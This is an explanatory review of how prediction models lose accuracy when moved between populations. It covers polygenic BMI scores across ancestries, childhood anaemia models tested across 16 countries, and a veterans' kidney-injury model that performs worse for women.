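Most variants in a score probably don't affect weight themselves. They are markers that lie close to a variant that does, and people tend to inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together. The resulting correlation, called linkage disequilibrium, differs between populations because their DNA has been through different histories of mixing and reshuffling. *Theoretical and empirical quantification of the accuracy of polygenic scores* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the squared correlation between the marker and the causal variant is 0.8 in the training population and 0.6 in the target population. The marker then explains 1 − 0.6 / 0.8 = 25% less of the variation in the target population, even if the causal variant has the same effect in both.

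Variants also differ in frequency between populations. If p is the frequency of the counted version and β is the effect of each copy on BMI, the variant adds 2p(1 − p)β² to the variance of BMI. That is 0.48β² when p is 40% but only 0.095β², a fifth as much, when p is 5%. A version that is common in Africa and absent from Europe gets no weight in a score built from a European study. *Interpreting polygenic scores, polygenic adaptation, and human phenotypic differences* lists such missing variants among the reasons scores may not transfer.

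A causal variant may also have a different effect in another population, but this seems to matter less. *Hidden structure in polygenic scores and the challenge of disentangling ancestry interactions* cites evidence that variants' average effects on height correlate at 0.94 between European and African ancestry backgrounds. The formula that Wang and colleagues derive multiplies the score's R² by the square of this correlation, so a correlation of 0.94 would reduce R² by about 12%. The correlation could be lower for BMI, since diet and exercise affect adults' weight but not their height.

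The environment can lower R² even when the genes have the same effects. Suppose a score accounts for 2 units of variance in a population where the total variance of BMI is 20, giving an R² of 10%. If very unequal access to food raises the total to 40 in another population, and the score still accounts for 2 units, R² falls to 5%. The environment can also change how much the genes affect weight. For example, an inherited tendency to overeat will add little weight where food is scarce.

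Wang and colleagues estimated how much of the loss in accuracy comes from differences in linkage and variant frequency between ancestries. They used DNA from about 350,000 participants in UK Biobank, a research database of British volunteers, who are healthier on average than the British public. They simulated traits for which every causal variant had the same effect in all ancestries. In these simulations, a score trained on Europeans kept 46% of its R² in people of African ancestry, 77% in East Asians and 91% in South Asians. For real traits such as BMI, differences in linkage and frequency could explain 70% to 80% of the loss in people of African ancestry.

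However, these participants all lived in Britain, and environment probably accounts for more of the loss when researchers use a score from Britain in Africa. Results for behaviour are another hint that environment matters. *Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use* reports that scores for substance use built on people of European ancestry keep only 3.8% of their accuracy in people of African ancestry, while those for physical traits and diseases keep 20% to 24%.

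### A score from 5.1 million people

*Polygenic prediction of body mass index and obesity through the life course* (Smit, Wade and colleagues, 2025) drew on genetic studies of up to 5.1 million people, including customers of the DNA-testing company 23andMe. Of these, 71.1% had European ancestry, 14.4% were Hispanic, 8.4% had East Asian ancestry, 4.6% African and 1.5% South Asian. Most of the African group were African Americans.

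The researchers made a separate score from each group's data and added the five scores, with multipliers chosen to suit each target population. Pooling helped the groups with little data of their own. Compared with the score from a group's own data alone, the combined score explained 2.6 times as much variance in UK Biobank participants of African ancestry and 2.8 times as much in South Asians. European weights still add information for these groups because they come from so many people, even though they are a poor match.

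The table gives results for people whose data the researchers had not used to build the score. The correlation between score and BMI, r, is the square root of the explained variance. The last column gives the chance that, of two random people from the same population, the one with the higher score also has the higher BMI. If the score and BMI both follow a bell curve, this chance is 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π.

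| Population | Variance explained | Correlation | Higher score, higher BMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| European ancestry, UK Biobank | 17.6% | 0.42 | 64% |
| East Asian Americans | 16% | 0.40 | 63% |
| African Americans, BioMe Biobank | 6.3% | 0.25 | 58% |
| African Americans, US veterans | 5.1% | 0.23 | 57% |
| Rural Ugandans | 2.2% | 0.15 | 55% |

A coin toss would be right 50% of the time. The East Asian figure comes from fewer than 2,000 people and has a margin of error of 3 to 4 percentage points, so the true value could be well below the European one.

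Even in UK Biobank, the score only slightly narrows the range of likely BMIs for one person. A score one standard deviation higher goes with a BMI 1.98 units higher, which implies that BMI has a standard deviation of about 4.7. The best guess without the score is the average BMI, and about 95% of people are within 9.3 units of it. Using the score reduces that margin to 8.4 units. If the average BMI is 27, someone with a score one standard deviation above the mean has a predicted BMI of 29, but could easily have any BMI from 21 to 37, a range from normal weight to type II obesity. Among the Ugandans, the score narrows the margin by only 1%.

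The score is more informative at the extremes. In the 1% of European-ancestry participants with the highest scores, 69.5% were obese, compared with 1.7% in the lowest 1%. The score may also be useful early in life, before a child's own weight predicts much. When Smit and colleagues tested this in children from southwest England, facts known at birth, such as the mother's BMI, explained 11% of the variance in BMI at age 8, and adding the score raised this to 21%. The score is therefore a promising addition to prediction models used at birth, like the Finnish one, but this test doesn't show whether it would help for Ugandan or African American children.

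Smit and colleagues attribute the poor results in people of African ancestry mainly to the shortage of African training data, especially from Africa itself, and to differences in the frequency of genetic variants and the linkage between them. For Uganda, they also cite the environment and its interaction with genes. Only 4.3% of the Ugandans were obese, compared with more than 45% of each ancestry group among the US veterans. If few Ugandans can eat more than they need, inherited differences in appetite may have little effect on their weight.

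### The All of Us score

Lu, Stalter and colleagues (2026), in *A multi-ancestry polygenic risk score for body mass index*, compared ancestry groups within one country, which makes their environments somewhat more alike. They combined five ancestry-specific scores using 39,685 participants in All of Us, a large US health research programme, and tested the combined score on 158,743 others. Unlike Smit and colleagues, they used the same multipliers for everyone. The "Admixed American" group consists of people with the mixed ancestry typical of Latin America.

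| Ancestry | People in the training studies, up to | Variants found | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| European | 1,666,000 | 5,875 | 9.88% |
| Admixed American | 58,000 | 312 | 7.79% |
| South Asian | 43,000 | 79 | 7.23% |
| East Asian | 266,000 | 702 | 6.46% |
| African | 140,000 | 945 | 2.60% |

The amount of training data from a person's own group does not alone determine how well the score works for them. The African group had three times as much training data as the South Asian group, but the score explained about a third as much of the variance in body weight. A likely reason is that the European score got the largest multiplier, so the result for each group depends heavily on how well European weights transfer to it. On a standard measure, Wang and colleagues put the genetic distance from Europeans at about 0.06 for Asian populations and 0.14 for African populations.

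The low figure does not mean that genes matter less to the weight of people with African ancestry. Lauer and colleagues estimate that common variants could explain 29% of the variance in BMI in this group and 19% in East Asians. The score therefore accounts for about 9% of the variance that common variants could explain in the African group and 35% in the East Asian group.

Lu and colleagues also tested the score derived from 5.1 million people on the same participants. It explained more variance than their own score, but its typical values differed substantially between ancestry groups. If one group has a higher average score merely because certain markers are more common in it, a clinic that contacts everyone above a fixed score will contact more of that group's members, whether or not they are heavier. Comparing people only with others of similar ancestry removes this error. Smit and colleagues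 made this kind of adjustment when they estimated the odds of obesity for people with the highest scores.

### Adding the score to a weight-gain model

Doctors can measure an adult's current BMI directly, so a genetic score is useful mainly if it predicts future weight. Lu and colleagues followed 78,219 participants for about two years. The odds of gaining at least 10% of body weight rose 27% with each standard deviation increase in the score. The increase was 14% in people of African ancestry and 56% in East Asians.

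Lauer and colleagues then added the score to a model that predicts the same outcome from age, sex, BMI, diagnoses and laboratory results. They trained the model on records from 60% of 40,205 All of Us participants who were overweight or had type I obesity, and tested it on the rest. Adding the score raised the AUC from 0.697 to 0.705. Without the score, doctors who flagged the 20% of people at highest predicted risk would catch 41.6% of the roughly 1,500 who went on to gain the weight. With it, they would catch 41.9%, or about five more people. Among participants under 40, the AUC was slightly lower with the score (0.613 against 0.626), though the difference could be chance.

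A 27% increase in the odds per standard deviation is easy to detect in a sample of 78,219, but a predictor of that strength has an AUC of only about 0.57 by itself. Lauer and colleagues suggest that the score also overlaps with present BMI, which already reflects a person's genes. They add that the influence of genes on BMI peaks around puberty and then declines, and their participants were 51 on average. The English results fit this explanation, because the score also added less there once children were old enough for their BMI to be a good predictor. Adding the score at age 5 raised the explained variance in BMI at 18 from 22% to 35%, while adding it at age 8 raised it only from 44% to 49%.

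Lauer and colleagues left race and ethnicity out of the model and did not report AUC separately for each ancestry group. Because the score is weakest in people of African ancestry, who were 23% of the participants, it probably improved prediction even less for them than for the other participants.

### Differences within Africa

The score from 5.1 million people explained more than twice as much variance in BMI in African Americans as in rural Ugandans, although both groups are labelled "African ancestry". In *Variability of polygenic prediction for body mass index in Africa*, Chikowore, Läll and colleagues (2024) looked for differences in prediction within Africa. They built a score from about 679,000 people, including 14,126 from studies of continental Africans, and tested it on participants from four African countries. It explained 0.93% of the variance in BMI in these participants, compared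 with 6.72% in Estonians.

Within the African average, the figure was about three times as high in the south (1.58%) as in the west (0.53%). With samples of 5,270 and 3,870 people, the margins of error are about 0.7 and 0.5 percentage points, so the true ratio could be much smaller or larger than three.

The researchers checked whether genetics could explain the difference. The variants in their scores had almost the same frequencies in both regions (a correlation of 0.99), and linkage faded similarly with distance along the DNA. A score tuned to southern Africans and another tuned to West Africans both worked better in the south, so a mismatch between score and region was not the main problem. The way people lived did differ between the regions, and the relation between score and BMI varied with physical activity, smoking, alcohol and wealth. Chikowore and colleagues conclude that these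 interactions matter more within Africa than variant frequency or linkage.

The evidence against a genetic explanation is good but incomplete, because the comparison covers only variants that can be detected in mostly European training data. Variants that affect weight only in West Africa would be missing from both the score and the comparison.

They also report that the tenth of Africans with the highest scores had a BMI 5.92 units above the tenth with the lowest, which is hard to reconcile with the low explained variance. A score that explains 0.93% of the variance has a correlation of about 0.10 with BMI, which should separate these groups by only a third of a standard deviation, or roughly 2 units. The larger figure may include differences between regions or peoples. If people in one region have higher scores on average and are also heavier for reasons unrelated to the variants in the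 score, they will be overrepresented in the top tenth and widen the gap.

Ding, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum*, found that accuracy changes gradually with a person's genetic ancestry. Dividing Africa into regions would therefore still leave arbitrary borders. A single accuracy figure for any ancestry group also averages over people for whom the score works better and worse.

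### What more varied data has achieved

More data have made scores more accurate in every ancestry group, but the gap in accuracy between people of European and African ancestry has not closed. Lankester and colleagues used an older score on women veterans. Its weights came from about 239,000 people, or 339,000 by Smit and colleagues' count, most of them European.

| Test | People in the training studies | European ancestry | African ancestry | Ratio |
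|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lankester and colleagues, US women veterans | 0.24 or 0.34 million | 5.1% | 1.7% | 0.33 |
| Lu and colleagues, All of Us | 2.2 million | 9.9% | 2.6% | 0.26 |
| Smit and colleagues, Britons and African Americans | 5.1 million | 17.6% | 5.1% to 6.3% | 0.29 to 0.36 |
| Smit and colleagues, Britons and Ugandans | 5.1 million | 17.6% | 2.2% | 0.13 |

Environment affects the ratios in the last two rows more, because those rows compare people in different countries. Still, the explained variance in African Americans has stayed at roughly a quarter to a third of the European figure while the training data grew at least fifteenfold. The gap has widened from 3.4 to more than 11 percentage points.

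Adding people of the right ancestry seems to improve a score much more efficiently than adding people in general. Chikowore and colleagues used a second method to build one score from European and Japanese data and another that also included the 14,126 Africans. The Africans made up about 2% of the enlarged training data, but including them raised the explained variance in Africa from 0.45% to 0.71%, an increase of more than half. Smit and colleagues trained their score on at least 15 times as many people as the older score, and it explained two to three times as much variance. Several hundred thousand participants from different parts of Africa might therefore improve prediction for Africans more than millions of additional Europeans would, though no one has yet assembled such a dataset.

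If the differences in accuracy between southern and West Africa come from how people live, DNA alone may not be enough to make a score equally accurate in both places. The score would also need local information about diet, activity and wealth, and would lose the advantage of needing only a DNA sample.

In the meantime, Smit and colleagues suggest that clinics could give people their score only if it is accurate enough in their population. This would protect patients from nearly meaningless results, but for now many people of African ancestry would get no score.

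## Childhood anaemia in 16 countries, with each country's model tested on the others

Most of the tests so far trained a model on one population and tested it on a few others. In *Few-shot Cross-country Generalization of Tabular Machine Learning and Foundation Models*, Brima, Atemkeng and colleagues (2026) trained models on each of 16 countries and tested them on all the others. The models estimate whether a child aged 6 to 59 months has anaemia, a shortage of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood.

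The data come from the Demographic and Health Surveys, national household surveys that ask much the same questions in every country. The 68,856 children lived in ten African countries, Haiti, Guatemala, Bolivia, Jordan, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan. Survey workers tested their blood, and a child counted as anaemic if haemoglobin was below 11 g/dL after adjusting for altitude. The adjustment is needed because people who live at high altitude naturally have more haemoglobin. The outcome was measured, unlike in the obesity web survey, and was defined the same way in every country. The predictors include the child's age, height, weight and recent illnesses, the mother's education, the household's wealth and the altitude.

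Brima and colleagues compared four kinds of model: logistic regression, XGBoost, LightGBM and TabPFN. XGBoost and LightGBM add up the outputs of many small decision trees. TabPFN is a neural network that its developers trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. A researcher gives it some labelled records and an unlabelled one, and it predicts the missing label without fitting new parameters for the task.

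### Three ways to divide the children

The researchers first measured accuracy within each country by dividing its children into five parts, training on four and testing on the fifth. They then trained on 15 countries together and tested on the sixteenth, leaving out each country in turn. Finally, they trained on one country alone and tested on each of the other 15, which gives 16 × 15 = 240 pairs of training and test countries.

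Training a model on all countries but one and testing it on the one left out is called leave-one-country-out testing. It is a case of internal-external cross-validation, which *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* describes for any dataset made up of clusters such as hospitals or regions. Researchers get many external tests without collecting new data. *Developing clinical prediction models* recommends training the final model on all the data afterwards, and cites HIV models tested this way in Côte d'Ivoire, South Africa and Malawi. *Untapped potential of multicenter studies* points out that the method can't show how a model would perform in a kind of place missing from the dataset. The anaemia surveys, for example, include no rich Western country.

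### The loss in a held-out country

Brima and colleagues summarize the AUCs as 0.59 to 0.76 within countries, 0.58 to 0.69 in held-out countries and mostly 0.55 to 0.72 for single pairs of countries. Some results in their tables fall outside these ranges, including two in the table below.

| Country tested | Logistic regression, home | Logistic regression, held out | TabPFN, home | TabPFN, held out |
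|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armenia | 0.721 | 0.634 | 0.757 | 0.650 |
| Guatemala | 0.712 | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.690 |
| Ghana | 0.674 | 0.668 | 0.680 | 0.593 |
| Jordan | 0.676 | 0.613 | 0.683 | 0.601 |
| Bolivia | 0.677 | 0.495 | 0.712 | 0.638 |
| Liberia | 0.529 | 0.594 | 0.600 | 0.585 |
| Average of all 16 | 0.664 | 0.633 | 0.685 | 0.630 |

When models were tested in the country they were trained on, Armenia and Guatemala had the highest AUCs, and Liberia and Sierra Leone were among the lowest. Models trained in other countries performed best when tested on Guatemala.

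The average loss was 0.03 for logistic regression, 0.06 for TabPFN and between the two for the tree models. These losses are modest, and de Dombal's doubt that a model could ever work outside the place it was built looks too pessimistic here. But the models were not much better than guessing even in their own countries. TabPFN's margin over guessing (0.5) fell from 0.185 to 0.130, or by 30%. The models from abroad also had far more training data. A Ghanaian model was trained on about 3,000 children, and the model that replaced it on 65,000 from other countries. With equal amounts of data, the loss would probably have been larger.

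Having similar countries in the training data may help. Logistic regression lost 0.01 on average in the ten African countries, where the training data included the other nine. It lost 0.07 in the six non-African countries, or 0.05 without Bolivia. The difference was smaller for TabPFN, which lost 0.05 in the African countries and 0.07 in the others.

Brima and colleagues conclude that the target country matters more than the choice of model, and this is true on average. Averaged over the four models, the AUC in held-out countries ranged from 0.58 in Liberia to 0.69 in Guatemala, while the models' averages differed by only 0.01. But the models differed more within some countries. In Ghana, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.67 (0.65 to 0.69) and LightGBM 0.57 (0.55 to 0.59). These confidence intervals, from the paper's own table, contradict its statement that the intervals for different models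 overlapped in every held-out country. In Bolivia, logistic regression did no better than guessing, while both tree models reached about 0.65.

Altitude could explain the Bolivian result, which Brima and colleagues do not discuss. Altitude was one of the most influential predictors, and many Bolivians live at higher altitudes than almost anyone in the other surveys. Logistic regression extends its straight line beyond the altitudes in its training data, where the line may be badly wrong, whereas a decision tree treats all altitudes above its highest dividing point alike.

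Logistic regression was the least accurate model on average in the training countries but the most accurate in held-out countries, where it was best or tied for best in 11 of 16. A more flexible model can pick up more patterns that hold only in the training countries. A country that wants to import a model therefore shouldn't choose one based on its accuracy in the countries where it was trained.

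### Larger losses and inflated scores

Models for other outcomes transfer less well. *Predicting documented prior intentional self-harm in emergency departments* reports a model with an AUC of 0.80 on an ordinary test set from 14 European countries. The average AUC was 0.66 when the model was tested on countries left out of training. The self-harm outcome depends on what hospital staff record, and in Sweden 97% of the records said "no" or "unknown". Anaemia is measured by survey workers using blood tests, so local recording habits affect it much less.

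Two other teams report much higher AUCs for anaemia than Brima and colleagues do. Gedefaw, Worku and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable machine learning for predicting childhood anemia in Sub-Saharan Africa*, pooled surveys from 26 African countries, split the children at random and got an AUC of 0.84. Their model's inputs included each child's country, and anaemia rates ranged from 37% in Rwanda to 80% in Mali. Ranking children only by their country's anaemia rate would give an AUC of 0.62 in these data. But country rates don't help a health worker in Mali decide which Malian children to test, and the training data has no rate for a new country. The reported scores also seem to contain an error, because the accuracy, precision and recall are consistent only if about 24% of the test children were positive, but 62% of the children in the dataset were anaemic.

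Tekeba, Baykemagn and colleagues (2026), in *An ensemble machine learning approach for predicting anemia among under-five children*, report an AUC of 0.90 from a random split of data from 17 countries. They write that they applied SMOTE only to the training data, where 81% of the children were anaemic before SMOTE. Yet their scores imply that half the test set was anaemic. If the test set also contained synthetic records from SMOTE, the result has the same weakness as the scores from the obesity web survey. Neither team held out a country, so their high AUCs are no evidence that anaemia models work better in new countries than Brima and colleagues found.

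### Transfer that works in only one direction

In tests between pairs of countries, a model from country A could do well in B while a model from B did badly in A. Models trained in Ghana, Guatemala, Haiti and Bolivia did well elsewhere, while those from Armenia and Jordan did poorly in most other countries. Some logistic regressions had AUCs as low as 0.40. An AUC of 0.40 means the model ranks an anaemic child below a healthy one 60% of the time, so at least one of its predictors probably has the opposite relationship with anaemia in the new country.

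Brima and colleagues attribute the difference to variety, because a model can learn more from a country where anaemia has many causes. Altitude shows how this can make a model transfer well from one country to another but not in the other direction. In a hypothetical flat country, 20% of older children and 40% of younger children are anaemic. In a mountainous country, half the children live in lowlands with the same risks, and the other half live at high altitude, where 50% of older children and 70% of younger children are anaemic. Each country has equal numbers of older and younger children.

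| | AUC in the flat country | AUC in the mountainous country |
|---|---|---|
| Model from the flat country | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Model from the mountainous country | 0.62 | 0.70 |

The model trained in the flat country could not learn the effect of altitude, so it does 0.10 worse in the mountains than the local model. The model trained in the mountains does as well in the flat country as the local model, because everyone there lives at the same altitude and both models rank children by age alone. The real surveys partly fit this pattern. Altitude was a strong predictor in Guatemala and Bolivia, whose models worked well in other countries, and a weak one in low-lying Gambia. Bolivia's sample was the third smallest, so sample size alone cannot explain the pattern.

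The 240 results appear only as colours on a grid, so exact figures for individual pairs of countries are unavailable. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* (Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for two hospital datasets, one from Dresden in Germany and one from the United States (MIMIC-IV). Six kinds of model were trained on intensive-care patients in each place and tested on those in the other.

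| Outcome | Loss of AUC, Dresden to US | Loss of AUC, US to Dresden |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.06 to 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.10 |
| Length of stay | 0.01 to 0.09 | 0.15 to 0.20 |
| Readmission | 0.01 to 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.09 |

Predictions of death worsened by about the same amount in both directions, but predictions of length of stay did not. For length of stay, the US XGBoost model scored 0.78 in the US and 0.58 in Dresden. Part of this drop arises because length of stay is harder to predict in Dresden, where the best local model reached only 0.74. The remaining gap of about 0.15 comes from using the American model instead of the local one. How long patients stay depends on each hospital's discharge rules and free beds as well as on their illness. *Bridging the EHR Divide* (2026) found a similar contrast with a model pre-trained on Taiwanese insurance records and adapted to American patients. Its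 predictions of disease risk transferred better than its predictions of outcomes that depend on how hospitals admit and discharge people.

*Forecasting stress transitions using ecological momentary assessment data and machine learning* describes a similar country-by-country test of models that forecast stress. Those models generally lost little performance when moved from one country to another, so transfer is not always one-sided.

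### Calibration, subgroups and missing answers

Brima and colleagues measured calibration only within countries. They sorted children into bands by predicted risk and averaged the gap between the predicted and observed frequency of anaemia. The mean gap was 4.2 percentage points for TabPFN, 4.8 for XGBoost, 5.2 for logistic regression and 6.9 for LightGBM. These are good results, because even a perfectly calibrated model would show a gap of roughly 3 points by chance on a test set of about 860 children, a fifth of the average country's sample.

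But a well-calibrated model can still be of little use to a doctor. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for anaemia, 0 for none), so lower is better. It depends on both calibration and how well the model separates children with anaemia from those without. In Liberia, where Gedefaw and colleagues report that 71% of children were anaemic, predicting a 71% risk for every child would score about 0.21. TabPFN scored 0.199, which is barely better, and LightGBM scored 0.218, which is worse. Brima and colleagues suggest that Liberia is hard to predict partly because anaemia is less common there, but these figures rule out that explanation.

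Calibration would probably be much worse abroad, because anaemia rates differ so much. Suppose anaemic children in Liberia and Rwanda give the same spread of answers, and healthy children in the two countries also match each other. A Rwandan child given a 60% risk by a calibrated Liberian model would then have a true risk of 26%, while a Liberian child given 60% by a calibrated Rwandan model would have a true risk of 86%. Recalibration could correct both errors.

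The subgroup tests found broadly similar AUCs for boys and girls, and for urban and rural children. Differences by age, mother's education and wealth were larger in some countries, including Liberia, Ghana and Sierra Leone. The widest gaps involved the youngest children, but there were only 44 to 153 of them per country, so chance may explain those gaps. The tests covered 13 of the 16 countries, leaving out Armenia, Bolivia and Jordan. Brima and colleagues say these three had too few children, but Jordan had 4,209. They are the only countries where every record lacked at least one predictor, and the subgroup sizes elsewhere roughly match the number of complete records. The researchers therefore seem to have left out every child with a missing answer, and anaemia may be harder to predict in these children.

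The main tests filled in missing answers for 53.3% of the children, using the median or most common value in the training data. If a country's survey did not ask a question, every child there got the same value, so that predictor could not help rank them. The surveys also date from 2008 (Bolivia) to 2024 (Malawi), so some of the differences between countries may be changes over time. Both problems could make transfer look worse than it would be between complete surveys from the same year.

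The AUCs are modest even in each model's own country, probably also because the shared predictors leave out malaria, diet and inherited blood disorders, which cause much of the anaemia in some of these countries. Difficulty depends on the task as well as the country. Sierra Leone had an AUC of about 0.60 for anaemia when held out, but 0.84 in a study of child development, *Pre-trained Encoders for Global Child Development* (Fahim and Karim, 2026).

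### How many local records a country needs

A country with no suitable model can also collect some records and train its own. Brima and colleagues tested this by training models on 1% to 20% of each country's children. With fewer than about 200 children to train on, TabPFN ranked children by their risk of anaemia better than the other three models did. With the smallest samples in Guatemala, Haiti, Malawi and Gambia, its AUC was 0.10 to 0.15 higher than logistic regression's. The other models caught up as the samples grew.

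TabPFN seems to have no such advantage in larger datasets. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) compared it with twelve conventional models on twelve medical tasks. TabPFN beat the best conventional model on only two tasks, though most differences were within 0.02. Comparing it with the best of twelve models on each task favours the conventional models. The smallest dataset had 788 patients, so the results do not contradict TabPFN's lead below 200. Both teams used older versions of TabPFN than the newest ones that DuckDB's *anofox tabfm* supports.

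Brima and colleagues did not test whether a model trained on 200 local records does better than one from abroad. Fahim and Karim made a related comparison, using surveys of 357,709 children in 44 countries to predict whether a child's development was on track. Their neural network first learned to fill in hidden answers and then to predict the outcome. After a final adjustment on 50 local records, it had an average AUC of 0.65, compared with 0.61 for a model trained on those 50 alone. With 500 records, the figures were 0.73 and 0.72, so the foreign data added little. In Tuvalu, the network reached 0.68 without any local records, compared with 0.58 for a model trained on 50 local children.

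Bohlen and colleagues tested how many local patients a model needs before foreign data stop helping. To predict deaths in Dresden, they trained models on local patients alone, and then on the same patients plus 55,832 from the United States. Local data alone worked better from about 500 patients for logistic regression, 1,250 for a more flexible additive model and 4,250 for XGBoost. These thresholds depend on how the researchers combined the data. In a simple pool, 500 German patients make up less than 1% of the records, so the model mostly learns American patterns. Giving the local patients more weight might keep the foreign records useful at larger local sample sizes.

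## A kidney-injury model trained on US military veterans

The anaemia models lost accuracy when researchers used them in new countries. A model can also be less accurate for groups that were in its training data, particularly small groups. In July 2019, Google's AI company DeepMind and the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for veterans, announced a model that warns of acute kidney injury. Only about 6% of the patients in its data were women.

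Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function. Cao (2024), in *Development and Validation of Transportable, Clinically Applicable and Scalable Machine Learning Models*, reports that it occurs in 10% to 20% of hospital admissions. Doctors detect it from a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. By then the damage is often hard to reverse, so an earlier warning could help. DeepMind trained a neural network on the records of 703,782 adults to estimate every six hours whether an injury would occur in the next 48 hours. It had an AUC of 0.92 and gave advance warning of 55.8% of all injuries in hospital and 90.2% of those that later required dialysis, with two false alerts for every true one.

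The developers acknowledged at the time that the model did worse for women, as quoted in Fierce Biotech's *'Troubling' study finds Google's kidney disease-predicting AI performs worse in women*. The model caught 56.0% of men's injuries but 44.8% of women's. Because women had so few of the injuries, this 11-point gap lowered the overall figure by less than one point. Women were only about 6% of the 703,782 people in the dataset, but that is still about 45,000 women, more people than many of the obesity models had in total, so there were not necessarily too few for the model to learn from.

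### The Michigan reconstruction

DeepMind did not release the model, so outsiders could not test it, and the VA had not put it into use. Cao and colleagues at the University of Michigan built a similar one and published the results in 2022. They used the records of 278,813 patients, 94% of them men, from 118 VA hospitals. The VA's secure computers lacked the graphics processors that neural networks need, so the team used boosted decision trees, the same type of model as the XGBoost model in the anaemia study.

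The reconstructed model had an AUC of 0.820 on VA patients set aside for testing, compared with 0.889 for DeepMind's own boosted-tree version. The reconstruction used fewer inputs (1,467 instead of 3,599) and no billing codes, so the original may not have all the same faults.

The team then tested the model on 99,248 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, where half the patients were women. Kidney injury has three stages. In stage 1, creatinine rises by at least 0.3 mg/dL or to 1.5 times its usual level. In stage 2 it at least doubles, and in stage 3 it more than triples or reaches 4.0 mg/dL. The table gives the AUC for predicting an injury of each stage or higher.

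| Injury predicted | VA women | VA men | Michigan women | Michigan men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.794 | 0.819 | 0.848 | 0.844 |
| Stage 2 or worse | 0.764 | 0.775 | 0.650 | 0.662 |
| Stage 3 or worse | 0.711 | 0.839 | 0.763 | 0.827 |
| Needing dialysis | 0.893 | 0.954 | 0.956 | 0.955 |

The large gap between the sexes is at stage 3 in both places. In Michigan, the model ranked women as accurately as men for injuries of any kind and for dialysis, although Fierce Biotech reported that it misidentified women at all levels of severity.

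At stage 2, the model's AUC was about 0.11 lower in Michigan than at the VA for both women and men, a larger difference than the one between the sexes at any stage in Michigan. Part of the reason may be that the mix of mild and severe injuries varies between health systems. *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model* compares one US health system with five others. Injuries were rarer overall at the other five, but moderate and severe injuries were more common at three of them. Commercial models also need local tests. According to Mass General Brigham's *AI tool moderately successful at predicting hospitalization related kidney injury*, a model from the records company Epic performed worse on the hospital group's patients than in Epic's own validation.

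Calibration was also worse for women. The table shows the average gap between predicted and observed risk in Cao's results, in percentage points, which is the same measure used in the anaemia study. The observed risks are low because each prediction covers only the next 48 hours.

| | Women's risk | Average error | Men's risk | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VA, any injury | 2.00% | 0.43 | 3.62% | 0.21 |
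| Michigan, any injury | 3.18% | 0.67 | 4.34% | 0.64 |
| Michigan, stage 3 or worse | 0.32% | 0.16 | 0.46% | 0.10 |

In Michigan, the model's average error in predicting the risk of stage 3 kidney injury was half of the actual risk for women and about a fifth for men. It generally overestimated risk there, which would mean more false alarms. The difference between women and men in the VA data could be partly due to chance, because that test set included few women.

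### Updating the model with local patients

In a boosted-tree model, each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones, so researchers can extend a finished model by adding trees. The Michigan team added ten trees to the original 160, using 33,077 Michigan hospital stays that were not in the test set.

| AUC, stage 3 or worse | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
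| Michigan | 0.763 | 0.855 | 0.827 | 0.886 |
| VA | 0.711 | 0.691 | 0.839 | 0.828 |

In Michigan, the update cut the gap between the sexes from 0.064 to 0.030 and raised the AUC for stage 2 from 0.655 to 0.818. It made predictions of dialysis slightly worse. Calibration improved overall, but the average error for stage 3 fell from 0.10 to 0.05 points for men and only from 0.16 to 0.14 for women.

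At the VA, the gap at stage 3 grew from 0.128 to 0.138. Cao treats this increase as important evidence about the cause, but the VA figures for women come from very few patients.

### Why small groups hide errors

Suppose a subgroup test finds that a model catches a share s of the cases in a group, and the group has n cases. The 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(s × (1 − s) / n)

A sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points when measured on 50 cases, and about 2.5 points on 1,000. If the model detects 80% of cases in men and 70% in women, a test with 50 female cases will find no significant difference about two times in three, even if the figure for men is exact. Such a result is therefore weak evidence that the model works equally well for both sexes.

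As with calibration curves, a large group can contain too few people with the condition. Of the 15,759 women in the VA data, only 94 developed a stage 3 injury during their stay. To collect 1,000 such cases, researchers would need about 167,000 women.

The VA test set contained a fifth of these women, so the AUC of 0.711 is based on only about 20 patients with a stage 3 injury. The published confidence interval, 0.65 to 0.77, is too narrow because it treats 88 six-hour periods as separate cases, although one woman's injury can count in up to eight successive predictions. If each woman counted only once, the margin would be about 0.13 either way, and the interval would just reach the men's AUC of 0.839. The Michigan gap is much more reliable because it comes from about 700 hospital stays in which a woman developed a stage 3 injury.

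Small numbers can also exaggerate differences. The model's AUC for any injury ranged from 0.615 to 0.985 across VA hospitals, which Cao takes as a sign that the model may not work at every site. But the average hospital contributed about 470 test patients, of whom fewer than 50 developed an injury, so some of that range must be due to chance.

### How far the shortage of women explains the gap

Further training on a balanced population closed about half of the gap in Michigan and none of it at the VA. Cao argues that this training should have closed the gap completely if a shortage of women were the whole explanation.

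The team also checked whether differences between the patients explained why the model did worse for VA women than for Michigan women. VA women were older, more often Black or from another minority, and much less likely to have heart failure (6.5% against 23.2%). The researchers drew a sample of Michigan women that matched VA women on average age and on the shares who were white, had chronic kidney disease and had heart failure. The updated model's AUC for stage 3 was 0.856 in this sample, almost the same as for all Michigan women and far above the 0.691 at the VA. These four characteristics therefore do not explain the gap.

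Cao considers differences in medical practice a more likely explanation. This is plausible because the model's inputs include how many times staff measured each blood value and vital sign. If VA doctors order tests differently for women than for men, patterns the model learned from men could make its predictions for women less accurate. The study did not test this directly.

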